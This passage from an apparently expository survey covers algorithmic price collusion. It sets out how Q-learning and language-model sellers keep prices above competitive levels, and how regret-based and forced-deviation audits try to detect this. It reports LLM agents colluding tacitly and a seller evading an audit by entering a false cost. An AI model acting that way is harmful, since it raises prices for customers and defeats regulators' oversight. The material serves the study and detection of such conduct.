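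Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, so each earns 0.328 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.368 in that round, a gain of 0.040. If both then charge the competitive price in the next round, it earns 0.223, which is 0.105 less than if both had stayed at 1.81. Even one round of punishment makes the cut unprofitable, unless the seller gives the next round very little weight.

Neither seller in this example gives any weight to the other's profit. But an auditor who assumed they were playing a single-round game, as many estimates of conduct do, would infer that each seller weights the other's profit 0.71 times as much as its own.

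If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, and the auditor sees a price of 1.81 in every round. Two sellers that each maximise their own profit one round at a time would also charge 1.81 if the product cost 1.39 to make instead of 1. As long as costs and demand stay the same, the two price series are identical, so an auditor who doesn't know the costs can't tell whether the price is above the competitive level.

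### Programs that learned to charge more

Calvano and colleagues had programs set prices in this market using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from 1989. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table held 3,375 estimates. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually relied more on their estimates. Each maximised only its own profit, with every round counting 0.95 times as much as the one before.

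Nearly all pairs of programs settled into stable behaviour, though this took 850,000 rounds on average at a typical setting. Their profits were then 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. This profit index is higher than the price index because profits change little near the monopoly price. For example, a price of 1.81 gives 0.75 on the price index but 0.92 on the profit index.

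There is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept these prices up. Programs that couldn't punish price cuts, because they had no memory of past prices, earned little more than competitive profits, and so did programs that gave the future little weight. Programs also retaliated when a rival was forced to cut its price. But this evidence all came from experimenting with the programs rather than from watching their prices.

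In 2020 it was also doubtful that firms could use such programs. A seller that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,000 years to complete 850,000 rounds, unless it could first train the program in a realistic simulation.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms its own model, with plain instructions to maximise long-run profit. The models were given past prices and their own sales, but not the demand formula. The instructions didn't suggest colluding or mention that the rival was also a program. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. A 2026 version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the original GPT-4.

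Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One set repeated that the firm should focus on long-run profit, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. Another pointed out that a lower price could increase sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Both sets gave the models the same goal, so an auditor who tried to infer the goal from the price level would have wrongly concluded that the goals differed.

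The models wrote down their reasoning before setting a price, and those with the first set of instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. To find out whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the model's text with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. The ordinary price records also fit a strategy of punishing low prices, since a low price by one firm tended to lead to lower prices by the other, an effect that faded over several rounds.

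Other language models keep prices high with much less punishment. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) expanded the market to four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and told each to maximise long-run profit. The table shows the last 50 of 200 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, in markets where all four sellers used the same model.

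| Model | Average price | Price index | Profit index | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive sellers would have, even though the price index makes them look like the most successful cartel. Their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Their written plans contained rules for staying close to the other sellers' prices but no profit calculations.

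In four of the Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini seller had started. Each seller earned about 0.03 per round. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much. The models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. But a cartel would not choose a price this unprofitable, and a seller that understood demand would soon change it.

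Even the more profitable high prices seem to have depended more on inertia than on the threat of retaliation. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. This small difference shifted profit from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller, usually without provoking a response. The amount shifted was about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

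More capable models may behave differently. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had sellers commit to a pricing rule for 50 rounds, such as matching the rival's last price. Language models with reasoning often chose tit-for-tat rules, under which a seller responds to a price cut with its own, and reached higher prices than human participants did. Models without reasoning chose undercutting rules more often, and their prices were low.

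The same experiment shows why even a rule that punishes price cuts is uncertain evidence of what its owner wanted. Human participants reached the highest prices when the software offered them a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, and some may have picked it just because it was offered. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that the companies providing such tools can also benefit from high prices, for instance if they take a commission on sales.

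Real competitors are also likely to use different models. When each of Lee's four sellers used a different one, the profit index averaged only 0.02, and half of the runs ended near the competitive level. But mixing models didn't always lower prices. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone.

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, in local markets with two stations, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped a single adopter too, so the programs were probably affecting each other, though this can happen without any punishment.

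### High prices without a threat

One way is for each seller to ignore the other. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers that estimate demand from only their own past prices and sales. Each seller then charges the price that would maximise its revenue if the estimate were right, plus a small random amount so that it keeps learning.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's demand is 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. If a seller raises its price by 0.10 and its rival's price stays the same, it loses 0.10 units of sales. But if the two prices happen to have moved together, its rival's price was also 0.10 higher whenever its own was, so it lost only 0.06 units. The seller therefore underestimates how much raising its own price reduces its sales, and charges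 more.

The prices can settle higher if they have moved together more closely. If a change in either seller's price has on average come with a change half as large in the other's, both prices can settle at 1.79. If the two prices have always moved in step, both settle at 2.08, the price a cartel would choose. Wu and Zeevi describe such prices as "failures to learn".

In their simulations, most pairs of sellers that experimented at the same, gradually declining rate ended up charging more than the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level. They also prove that prices converge to that level if all sellers keep experimenting strongly enough. Sellers that take their rivals' prices into account earn more than sellers that ignore them, so firms have a reason to abandon the method that leads to these high prices.

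Once prices have settled, this market can look just like a cartel, but the two would respond differently to a price cut. A cartel member would retaliate, while a seller that doesn't look at its rival's price would notice only one round of poor sales, which would hardly change an estimate based on thousands of rounds. The sellers' random experiments include small price cuts, so a long enough record might distinguish the two, if a cartel would punish cuts that small.

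Sellers can also raise prices together because their programs make the same mistake at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies learning programs that don't observe their rivals. In the main example, each program keeps one estimate for a high price and one for a low price, and usually charges the price with the higher estimate. After each round, it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged.

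Suppose each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts the other earns 4, and the other earns nothing. The low price is better for a seller whatever its rival does. Now suppose both sellers' programs estimate that the high price earns 3, from rounds when both charged it, and that the low price earns 4, from experiments in which they undercut their rival. Both switch to the low price and earn 1. If each round moves the estimate for the low price a tenth of the way towards the latest profit, that estimate falls to 3.70, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. The estimate for the high price is still 3 because neither program has tried it again, so both return to it in the same round.

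An auditor would see four rounds of low prices and then a joint recovery, much like a price war in a cartel that punishes undercutting. But each program is trying to maximise only its own immediate profit, so neither is punishing the other. Real runs are less regular, because the programs experiment at random and don't always switch together. The cycles disappear if the programs update all their estimates at the same speed, for example because they can work out what the price they didn't choose would have earned.

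The timing of sellers' price changes can help rule out this explanation. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated two Q-learning programs in Calvano's market and varied how often they updated their prices at the same moment. When programs without memory updated independently, their profits fell to roughly the competitive level. If one program returns to the high price alone, its rival is still charging the low one, so the first program earns little and lowers its price again.

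Programs with memory maximised their own long-run profit. High prices and punishment survived even with independent updates when these programs could observe the rival's current price. Both mostly disappeared when the programs could observe only the rival's average price since their own last update. High prices from sellers that update at unrelated times are therefore unlikely to come from linked mistakes, at least if the sellers use programs like these, but punishment is still possible if each can observe the other's current price.

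Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could publish averages instead of current prices, and warn against rules that make sellers update their prices together. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change prices simultaneously once a day. The rule was meant to help drivers compare prices, but most researchers who have studied it associate it with higher prices and tacit collusion.

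### What the law asks, and a test for it

Competition law doesn't depend on what a program maximises. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that in most countries competitors break the law if they agree to limit competition, but not if each independently keeps its price high because it expects the others to react. In 1988 an American appeals court gave a practical reason for allowing such independent pricing, which was that judges could hardly devise an enforceable order against it.

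Two programs that punish each other's price cuts may therefore be legal if their owners never agreed on anything. Owners who arranged to update prices at the same moment, for instance, could have an illegal agreement even if each program maximises immediate profit. But owners can't simply blame the software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department's case against RealPage, the rental software company, ended in a settlement, so it didn't produce a verdict on what separates legal from illegal pricing.

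Carissimo and colleagues look for evidence of an agreement in how the owners set up their programs. They simulate two Q-learning programs in a simple market where prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and there are no costs. Each owner chooses how fast its program learns, how often it tries a random price, and how much weight it gives to future profit. With ten values for each setting, each owner has 1,000 options, so the two owners together have a million possible combinations.

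The owners' choices are mutual best responses in only one pair, meaning that neither owner could earn more by changing its own settings alone. In that pair, both programs have the same settings and choose about 28 percent of their prices at random. Their prices fluctuate and average only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs that do best for both owners combine a fast, erratic learner with a slow, cautious one. Carissimo and colleagues argue that owners would have to coordinate to reach such a pair or steady high prices.

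Their proposed test takes two series of prices and asks three questions:

1. Do the prices keep varying at random?
2. Do both sellers' prices have similar distributions?
3. Is the average price close to the bottom of the possible range?

The test rejects the hypothesis that the owners chose their settings competitively if any answer is no; otherwise, the prices are consistent with that hypothesis. An auditor can compare the distributions with each other and with simulated ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

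A rejection is weak evidence of collusion. Two sellers that always charge the competitive price of 1.473 fail the first question, just as two that always charge 1.81 do. Carissimo and colleagues list competitive pricing among the possible explanations for steady prices. Two sellers with high wholesale costs could fail the third question, because the simulated market has no costs. Two owners who kept the default settings of the same software might also fail without knowing about each other.

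The test also assumes that both sellers use Q-learning, and that their owners know enough about each other's settings to choose the best response. It assumes that owners care about average profit while the programs are still learning, not just afterwards. An auditor would have to know demand and the range of possible prices well enough to simulate the market. Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies use.

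Even if these assumptions held, the test would provide no information about the goal the owners gave their programs, because in all million pairs each program maximises only its own profit. The pairs differ in how the programs learn and how far ahead they look.

Owners could set up language models jointly too. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two competing sellers the same additional instructions and had another language model revise them using both sellers' records. After three revisions, total profit hadn't changed significantly, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share under a monopoly. The revised instructions included advice to keep price differences stable and avoid ties. In Carissimo and colleagues' terms, this is coordination, because one optimiser set up both sellers. The evidence for coordination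 is the shared instructions, not the prices, since Lee's Claude sellers also settled on steady high prices, usually within 15 rounds, although nobody had tuned them together.

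## What can be inferred from the records of agents that are still learning?

Most of the methods so far assume that the agents have settled into an equilibrium, or at least a fixed way of behaving. Calvano's pricing programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, and an auditor may need an answer sooner. Some agents never settle. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises ties. They take turns switching to whatever beats the other's current move, and so repeat the same six pairs of moves forever. In every round one player loses and would gain by switching, so no round is a Nash equilibrium. Over the whole record, though, each player wins half the time. Neither would have done better by always playing paper, for instance, or by playing paper each time it actually played rock.

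An auditor can therefore replace the assumption of equilibrium with a weaker one, that each agent has low regret.

### Two kinds of regret

Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by following an alternative rule on the same history. Everyone else's actions stay as they were, so regret ignores any reaction that the alternative might have provoked. In the simplest version, the alternative is to take one fixed action in every round. If uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent took, its regret over T rounds is

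max over a of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(a) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each action the agent took. If σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to every action, calibrated regret is

max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Suppose a café has equally many quiet and busy days, and the table shows what it would earn at each price.

| Sandwich price | Quiet day | Busy day | Average at this fixed price |
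|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 88 | 64 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The café charges 3 on quiet days and 5 on busy ones, and earns 70 on average. No fixed price would earn as much, so its regret is slightly negative. But replacing every 5 with a 4 would raise the average to 74, so its calibrated regret is 4. The auditor doesn't need to know which days were busy, because the café's prices show that it could tell them apart.

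It is reasonable to expect low regret from a well-designed learning program. One simple method chooses actions at random, with exponentially more weight on those that would have earned more so far. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.03 per round, whatever the other agents do, according to a bound in Hartline's review. Some learning methods in use, such as Q-learning, have no such guarantee.

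### What is a click worth?

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used regret to infer how much advertisers value a click. Search engines sell advertising positions by auction. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, higher bids generally win better positions, and the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine has every bid and knows the rules, so it can rerun past auctions with a different bid and calculate the resulting clicks and payments. It doesn't know v, how much the advertiser values a click.

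Suppose that one fixed alternative bid would have changed the advertiser's average clicks by ΔP and its average payment by ΔC. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then

v·ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε.

For example, an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day and pays 100 dollars. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for 150 dollars. The extra clicks would have cost 2.50 dollars each, so an advertiser with no regret can't value a click at more than that. A lower bid would have brought 80 clicks for 70 dollars. The last 20 clicks therefore cost the advertiser 1.50 dollars each, so a click must be worth at least that much to it. If its regret could be as high as 10 dollars a day, the range widens to between 1 and 3 dollars. Every other possible bid adds a similar inequality.

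Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have cost only 40 dollars, a click would have to be worth at least 3 dollars and at most 2.50. The contradiction disappears only if we allow a regret of at least 5 dollars a day, and at exactly 5 dollars the value is 2.75. Nekipelov and colleagues also estimate the value as the one with the smallest regret, but they measure regret as a fraction of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

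In a week of data from nine Bing advertisers in one industry, who changed their bids up to several times an hour, the average bid was typically about 60 percent of the inferred value. In each account, almost 30 percent of the listings (an advertisement paired with a search term) were consistent with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret consistent with the data was spread fairly evenly up to about 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

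Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on the high-regret listings. That may be right, but an advertiser could also show high regret because its value for a click changed during the week or because it wanted to appear above a particular rival. The method assumes that a click is worth a constant amount and that the advertiser cares about nothing else. A large minimum regret gives some warning that this assumption is wrong, while many equilibrium methods give no such warning.

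### Testing the method on people with known values

Bing's data couldn't show whether the inferred values were correct. Nisan and Noti (2018) could check this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* because they used data from an experiment in which they had assigned the values themselves. The 120 players competed in groups of five for advertising positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Each player was assigned a value of between 21 and 45 coins per click. The players never settled on a bid, and they changed their bids more often as the game went on.

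Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value from the second half of the game. The table compares the root-mean-square errors relative to the true values.

| Auction rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding one's true value is always best | Smallest regret | 23.37% |
| | Average bid | 23.38% |
| The rule search engines commonly use | Smallest regret | 25.51% |
| | Best response to the others' bids | 28.94% |
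| | A particular equilibrium | 30.60% |

Under the second rule, only the difference between the first and last methods was statistically significant. The regret method therefore did about as well as the other methods while assuming less, and the same procedure worked for both rules. According to Hartline, a 2021 study by Noti and Syrgkanis found that a related method predicted how bidders would behave if conditions changed, such as the supply of advertising space, better than the classical methods did.

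All the methods did much worse for players with low values. Under the first rule, errors were around 40 percent for players with the lowest value and 13 percent for those with the highest. The low-value players had bid too much. Their regret was more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned, compared with less than 6 percent for the highest-value players. Since the experimenters had assigned the values at random, the difference can't come from the players' education or character. Nisan and Noti think that players who should rationally have accepted the worst positions found this frustrating and kept trying to win. If so, they weren't bidding only for coins, and the method overestimated their value per click because they also wanted to win.

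Taking a weighted average of all possible values, with more weight on those that implied less regret, improved the estimates. The logic is that people reduce their regret without quite minimising it, so values that imply slightly more than the minimum regret are also informative.

*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) applies a similar idea to all the players of a game at once. Its method estimates payoffs by minimising the total amount players could have gained if each had changed only their own action. In simulated competition between firms that choose quantities, the method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data. Methods based on variational inequalities, the condition used earlier to infer drivers' costs from traffic, produced degenerate estimates.

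### Learning as evidence

Regret depends on the total of an agent's results, not their order. But the way an agent changes its behaviour can also reveal what it wants. In the earlier example, the second food van's settled habits were consistent with both liking the first van's company and wanting to avoid it.

Suppose the van is still learning. It keeps a score for the beach, and each day it moves the score a tenth of the way towards what the beach would have earned that day. Suppose the score is currently 1, which is the beach's average earnings under either motive. If the first van goes to the beach, the learning van's score rises to 1.1 if it seeks company and falls to 0.9 if it avoids company. The next day, it goes to the beach with probability 0.75 if it seeks company and 0.71 if it avoids it. This difference is small, but it would be detectable in a long enough record.

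*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) turns this into a general method that needs only a record of every agent's actions over time, with no data on payoffs. The method starts with a guess about the payoff rule, represented by a neural network. From this rule it calculates what each agent would have earned from every available action in each round, given what the others did. It uses these payoffs to update the agents' scores, then converts the scores into softmax probabilities for the next round. Finally, it adjusts the payoff rule to make the agents' recorded actions as likely as possible.

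An and Du prove an identifiability result for a simpler model, in which an agent responds by softmax to each combination of the others' actions. If the noise level is known, an auditor can infer from the agent's choices how much higher its payoff is from one action than from another, for each combination. As with a single agent, the auditor cannot recover a constant added to the payoffs (here one for each combination), or the scale of the payoffs if the noise level is unknown. The auditor still learns much more than from settled play, which reveals only averages. But the others must play each combination often enough for the auditor to estimate the agent's response.

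The method did well in four kinds of simulation:

- games with four agents and five actions, where a randomly generated neural network set the payoffs;
- congestion tolls with three agents and seven actions;
- subsidies for a public good, also with three agents and seven actions;
- games with 40 to 300 agents, where payoffs depended only on an agent's own action and on how many others chose each action.

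In the first, it recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated every entry of the payoff table separately. For tolls and subsidies, a model that already had the right formula did best, with almost no error. In the largest games, errors in payoff differences stayed very small, but predictions of agents' behavior under different learning settings got worse as the number of agents grew.

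The method's main weakness is that it assumes a particular learning rule. When An and Du gave it the wrong settings for the agents' learning, such as the wrong noise level, its predictions were far off. An auditor of real companies will rarely know these settings. The regret method doesn't need them, because it works for any agent that learns well enough.

The aim was to uncover a platform's hidden payment rule, not the agents' tastes. Only the payoffs that agents learn from can be inferred from the record, and these can combine the payment rule with the agents' tastes, just as the drivers' payoffs combined a toll with a dislike of the bridge.

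### Auditing a seller's record

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require sellers' pricing programs to show low calibrated regret. A seller with low calibrated regret charges close to the best price for itself given its rivals' prices, whereas colluding sellers charge more.

The test works even when threats of retaliation keep prices high, because regret is calculated as if rivals would not react. In Calvano's market, either of the two sellers charging 1.81 could have earned 0.040 more per round by undercutting the other, had the other's price stayed the same. That 0.040 is the seller's regret per round, however long the record is. The audit counts the seller as uncompetitive even if the threat of punishment made 1.81 the best price for long-run profit.

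For each round, the seller must provide a transcript showing the probability its program assigned to each price, the price it posted, and the quantity it sold. The auditor doesn't need the program's code or the rivals' prices. However, the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices, because the transcript doesn't include it.

The estimate relies on the program choosing prices at random. Suppose it posts a price of 6 in a tenth of rounds and sells 9 units each time. The auditor divides 9 by one tenth and records 90 for those rounds and zero for the others. The average over all rounds is 9, the true demand at that price. This works even if demand changes from round to round, because the random draw doesn't depend on those changes. A program that normally picks the price it considers best can produce the necessary data by occasionally posting a random one.

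The estimates are very noisy when some prices are rarely posted. For ten possible prices of at most 1, each posted at least 1 percent of the time, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds as a sufficient sample for a regret target of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but for now the audit suits only online markets with enormous numbers of transactions.

Having no regret against a fixed price would be an easier standard to meet, but colluding sellers could meet it. In Hartline and colleagues' example, the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value neither product at more than 0.50, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.178 per buyer on average, slightly more than the 0.177 it could get from the best fixed price, so it has no regret against a fixed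 price. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have calibrated regret.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the simple standard can fail even if no seller has private information about buyers. One seller can manipulate a rival whose program relies on average past results, so that both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds, while neither has lasting regret against a fixed price. This can't happen if both sellers have low calibrated regret, but it can if only one does. The other seller would then fail the audit, so the regulator has to audit both.

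### Prices a seller never tried

The 2024 audit requires a program to give every possible price some chance in every round. Real sellers avoid some prices, for example by charging 2.99 but never 3.00. The 2025 version allows this by assuming the worst about prices the seller couldn't have posted. Demand never rises with price, so the most a seller could have sold at one of these prices is what it would have sold at the nearest lower price it might have posted. If there is no such lower price, the audit assumes every customer would have bought. Pessimistic regret is the highest regret compatible with the data under these rules.

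The shop that avoids 3.00 loses very little, because the audit assumes only that it could have earned one more cent per sandwich. But a seller that has charged 8 in every round will normally fail if 9 was also a possible price, even if 8 was the best possible price, because the audit assumes that the seller would have sold just as many units at 9. Hartline and colleagues hold the seller responsible for providing the evidence. They also prove that, with enough data, no audit that reliably catches high calibrated regret can be more lenient than theirs.

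The auditor may know only a range for the seller's costs. It calculates the seller's regret at each cost in the range and takes the lowest, called the plausible regret. The seller passes if the plausible regret plus a margin for error is at most twice the target. With enough data, a seller will almost certainly pass if its pessimistic regret at its true cost is within the target, and will almost certainly fail if its regret is at least twice the target at every cost in the range.

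A pass means that the seller's prices would be nearly optimal for some cost in the range and some information the seller might have had. It applies only to the record, so a seller that tossed a coin to choose between a competitive program and a collusive one would pass if the coin picked the competitive one. Xu, Wu and colleagues argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) that tests that use only one seller's record can also miss coordination that shows only in how sellers' actions move together.

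Failing the test also doesn't reveal a seller's objective. The seller may be avoiding retaliation, giving weight to its rivals' profits, or learning badly. Lee's Gemini sellers that stayed at an unprofitable price of 3.00 would have very large regret even without colluding. This ambiguity matters a great deal to an auditor trying to identify a program's objective. Hartline and colleagues don't see it as a serious problem for a regulator, because a seller that wants profit has no good reason to use a program that optimises badly.

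### The same record at a different cost

Suppose a seller charges 8 and sells 5 units a day, and the auditor has estimated that it would sell 9 units at a price of 6. If a unit costs 2, the seller earns 30 a day and would have earned 36 at the lower price, so its regret is 6. If a unit costs 4, it earns 20 and would have earned only 18, so it has no reason to charge less. The two prices are equally profitable at a cost of 3.50. An auditor who can't rule out a cost of 3.50 or more has to pass the seller on this comparison.

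The two sellers at 1.81 benefit in the same way, because their regret is zero at a cost of 1.39. Uncertainty about the cost can only help the seller, because the audit uses the lowest regret across the range of possible costs.

Inferring advertisers' values involves the same trade-off. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed that regret was low and calculated the value, while the collusion audit needs a cost to calculate the regret. The record only relates the two quantities, so one must be known or assumed to find the other. Advertisers who had agreed to keep their bids down would therefore look like independent advertisers who valued clicks less.

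Hartline and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen with ordinary learning programs. They simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, each using a simple form of Q-learning that keeps one estimate per price and doesn't observe the rival. Each program was given its seller's true cost and posted a random price 1 percent of the time. In most of the 100 runs, each a million rounds long, the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

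The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who thought the cost could be 0.3 would not. More data wouldn't resolve this, because the pattern was similar when Hartline and colleagues calculated regret from the true demand.

These figures leave out the margin for error, which would dominate the result. If the random prices were spread evenly over the 19 possible prices, the published formula would give a margin of about 150 at 95 percent confidence, in a market where no seller can earn more than 1 per round. The full audit would therefore fail this seller whatever its cost, and would also fail a perfectly competitive seller with the same amount of random pricing.

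Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market. They also suggest requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter. With such a log, an auditor would have caught the sellers in this experiment, whose programs had the true costs. A seller who entered a cost of 0.3 instead of the true 0.1 would escape detection, because a program that maximised profit using the false cost would have low regret at that cost. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the log with the seller's invoices.

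## How much more can an auditor learn by testing the agents?

The regret audit does not account for how rivals would have reacted to a different price, and no record shows their reaction to a price that nobody charged. An auditor who can intervene in the market, or question the agents outside it, can find out how they would react.

As with flocks, the auditor may find only a response rule (what the agent does in each situation) and not the objective behind it. Suppose a seller charges 2 for a product that costs 1. Its rule might be to double the cost, to add 1 to it, or always to charge 2. If the cost rises to 1.50, the seller will charge 3, 2.50 or 2, depending on the rule. The auditor then knows which rule the seller follows, but not whether the seller chose it to maximise profit or picked it up by accident in training.

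### Choosing what the agent responds to

Bergerault and colleagues study a repeated game between a leader and a follower. In each round, the leader commits to a strategy, which can be random. The follower knows the strategy and responds by softmax, without considering later rounds. The leader sees the response and wants to learn enough about the follower's objective to choose its own best strategy.

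Suppose rangers patrol either the north or the south half of a park each morning, with equal probability, and a poacher also goes to each half equally often. The poacher may want to avoid the rangers, or to follow them because they know where the animals are. Being in the same half as the rangers is worth w more to the poacher than being in the other half, where w is −0.5 if the poacher wants to avoid them and 0.5 if the poacher wants to follow them. The poacher's noise level is 0.25. As with the food vans, the two motives produce identical records.

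The difference matters when the rangers want to protect elephants in the north. If they patrol there every morning, a poacher who avoids them stays in the south 88 percent of the time, while one who follows them goes north just as often. Bergerault and colleagues show how to construct such a pair of opposite objectives for any strategy, so a different fixed strategy wouldn't solve the problem in general.

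The leader therefore has to vary its strategy, and some strategies are more informative than others. For a follower with two actions and one unknown weight, the information from one response is

p(1 − p)D²/τ²,

where p is the probability of the first action, D is how much more of the weighted feature the first action offers on average, and τ is the noise level. In the park, D is the probability that the rangers are in the north minus the probability that they are in the south. It is zero when they divide their time equally, so the poacher's choices then contain no information about w. It is largest when they always go to the same place. The term p(1 − p) is small when the follower's choice is almost certain, because a predictable response tells the leader little.

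Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm applies this idea to an objective that is a weighted sum of d known features:

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader tries a mixture of its actions, calculated in advance so that every weight that can affect the follower's behaviour gets some testing.
2. It finds the weights that make the responses so far most likely.
3. It picks the strategy whose next response should be most informative about the combinations of weights that are still most uncertain.
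4. It observes one response, updates the weights and returns to the third step.

At the end, the leader adopts the strategy that would be best if the estimated weights were correct. After K rounds, not counting the warm-up, the expected loss from errors in the weights is at most of order √(d/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the loss thus takes four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games no method can improve on this rate, even if it chooses its strategies adaptively. However, the number of warm-up rounds that the proof requires grows exponentially with how strongly the follower's payoffs determine its choices, because a nearly deterministic follower rarely reveals how it ranks its other options.

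They tested the algorithm in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules and poachers among 23 locations. The poachers' payoff at a location was proportional to the value of its animals, reduced by up to two-thirds depending on how much of the location the patrol covered. The algorithm had to learn the weights on coverage, animal value and the product of the two.

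In 50 runs, it roughly matched or outperformed all the alternatives, including choosing patrols at random and observing poachers' responses to one expert patrol strategy. Its advantage over the best expert-based method was small for the rangers' original goal, but clearer when they switched to other goals, such as protecting different areas. This makes sense, because watching responses to one good strategy mostly shows the rangers what they need to know to keep using it.

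To use this method, an auditor has to take part in the game, for example as a buyer or a rival seller, and know the relevant features and the agent's noise level. The agent must also know the auditor's strategy. The result is closer to an objective than a plain record of responses is, because it predicts what the agent would do against strategies the auditor hasn't tried. But the auditor chooses the form of the objective, so the algorithm would return three weights even if the poacher simply followed a habit. The model also excludes the possibility that an agent looks ahead and responds misleadingly to get the leader to choose a worse strategy.

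### Forcing a price cut

An auditor who suspects a cartel may want to know only whether the sellers punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, answer this question with forced deviations, in which the auditor changes one agent's action and watches how the others respond.

Tran and Yu pause a simulated market and copy it exactly, including the sellers' histories and notes. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10 percent for one round, then let both markets continue. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the two markets could differ by chance. To prevent this, they give both markets the same random seeds, the numbers that determine each random choice. Any difference should then come from the price cut.

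If both sellers charge 1.81, for example, the forced cut lowers one price to 1.63. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. A positive response isn't necessarily punishment, because in Calvano's market a seller that maximises only its current profit also lowers its price, by 0.29 to 0.44 of its rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response above this level and check whether the cut loses money for the seller that made it.

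Three other kinds of test guard against misreading the results:

- Placebos are agents that have no reason to collude, such as a trader on its own or sellers told that only the current round counts. If they produce the same outcome, collusion isn't needed to explain it.
- Scale changes multiply all costs and prices by, say, ten. An equilibrium keeps the same place on the price index, but a fixed rule may not. One of the sellers that Tran and Yu trained always charged its cost plus 0.50, which is close to the competitive price at the original scale and far below it at ten times the scale.
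- Positive controls are agents known to punish, which the audit should detect.

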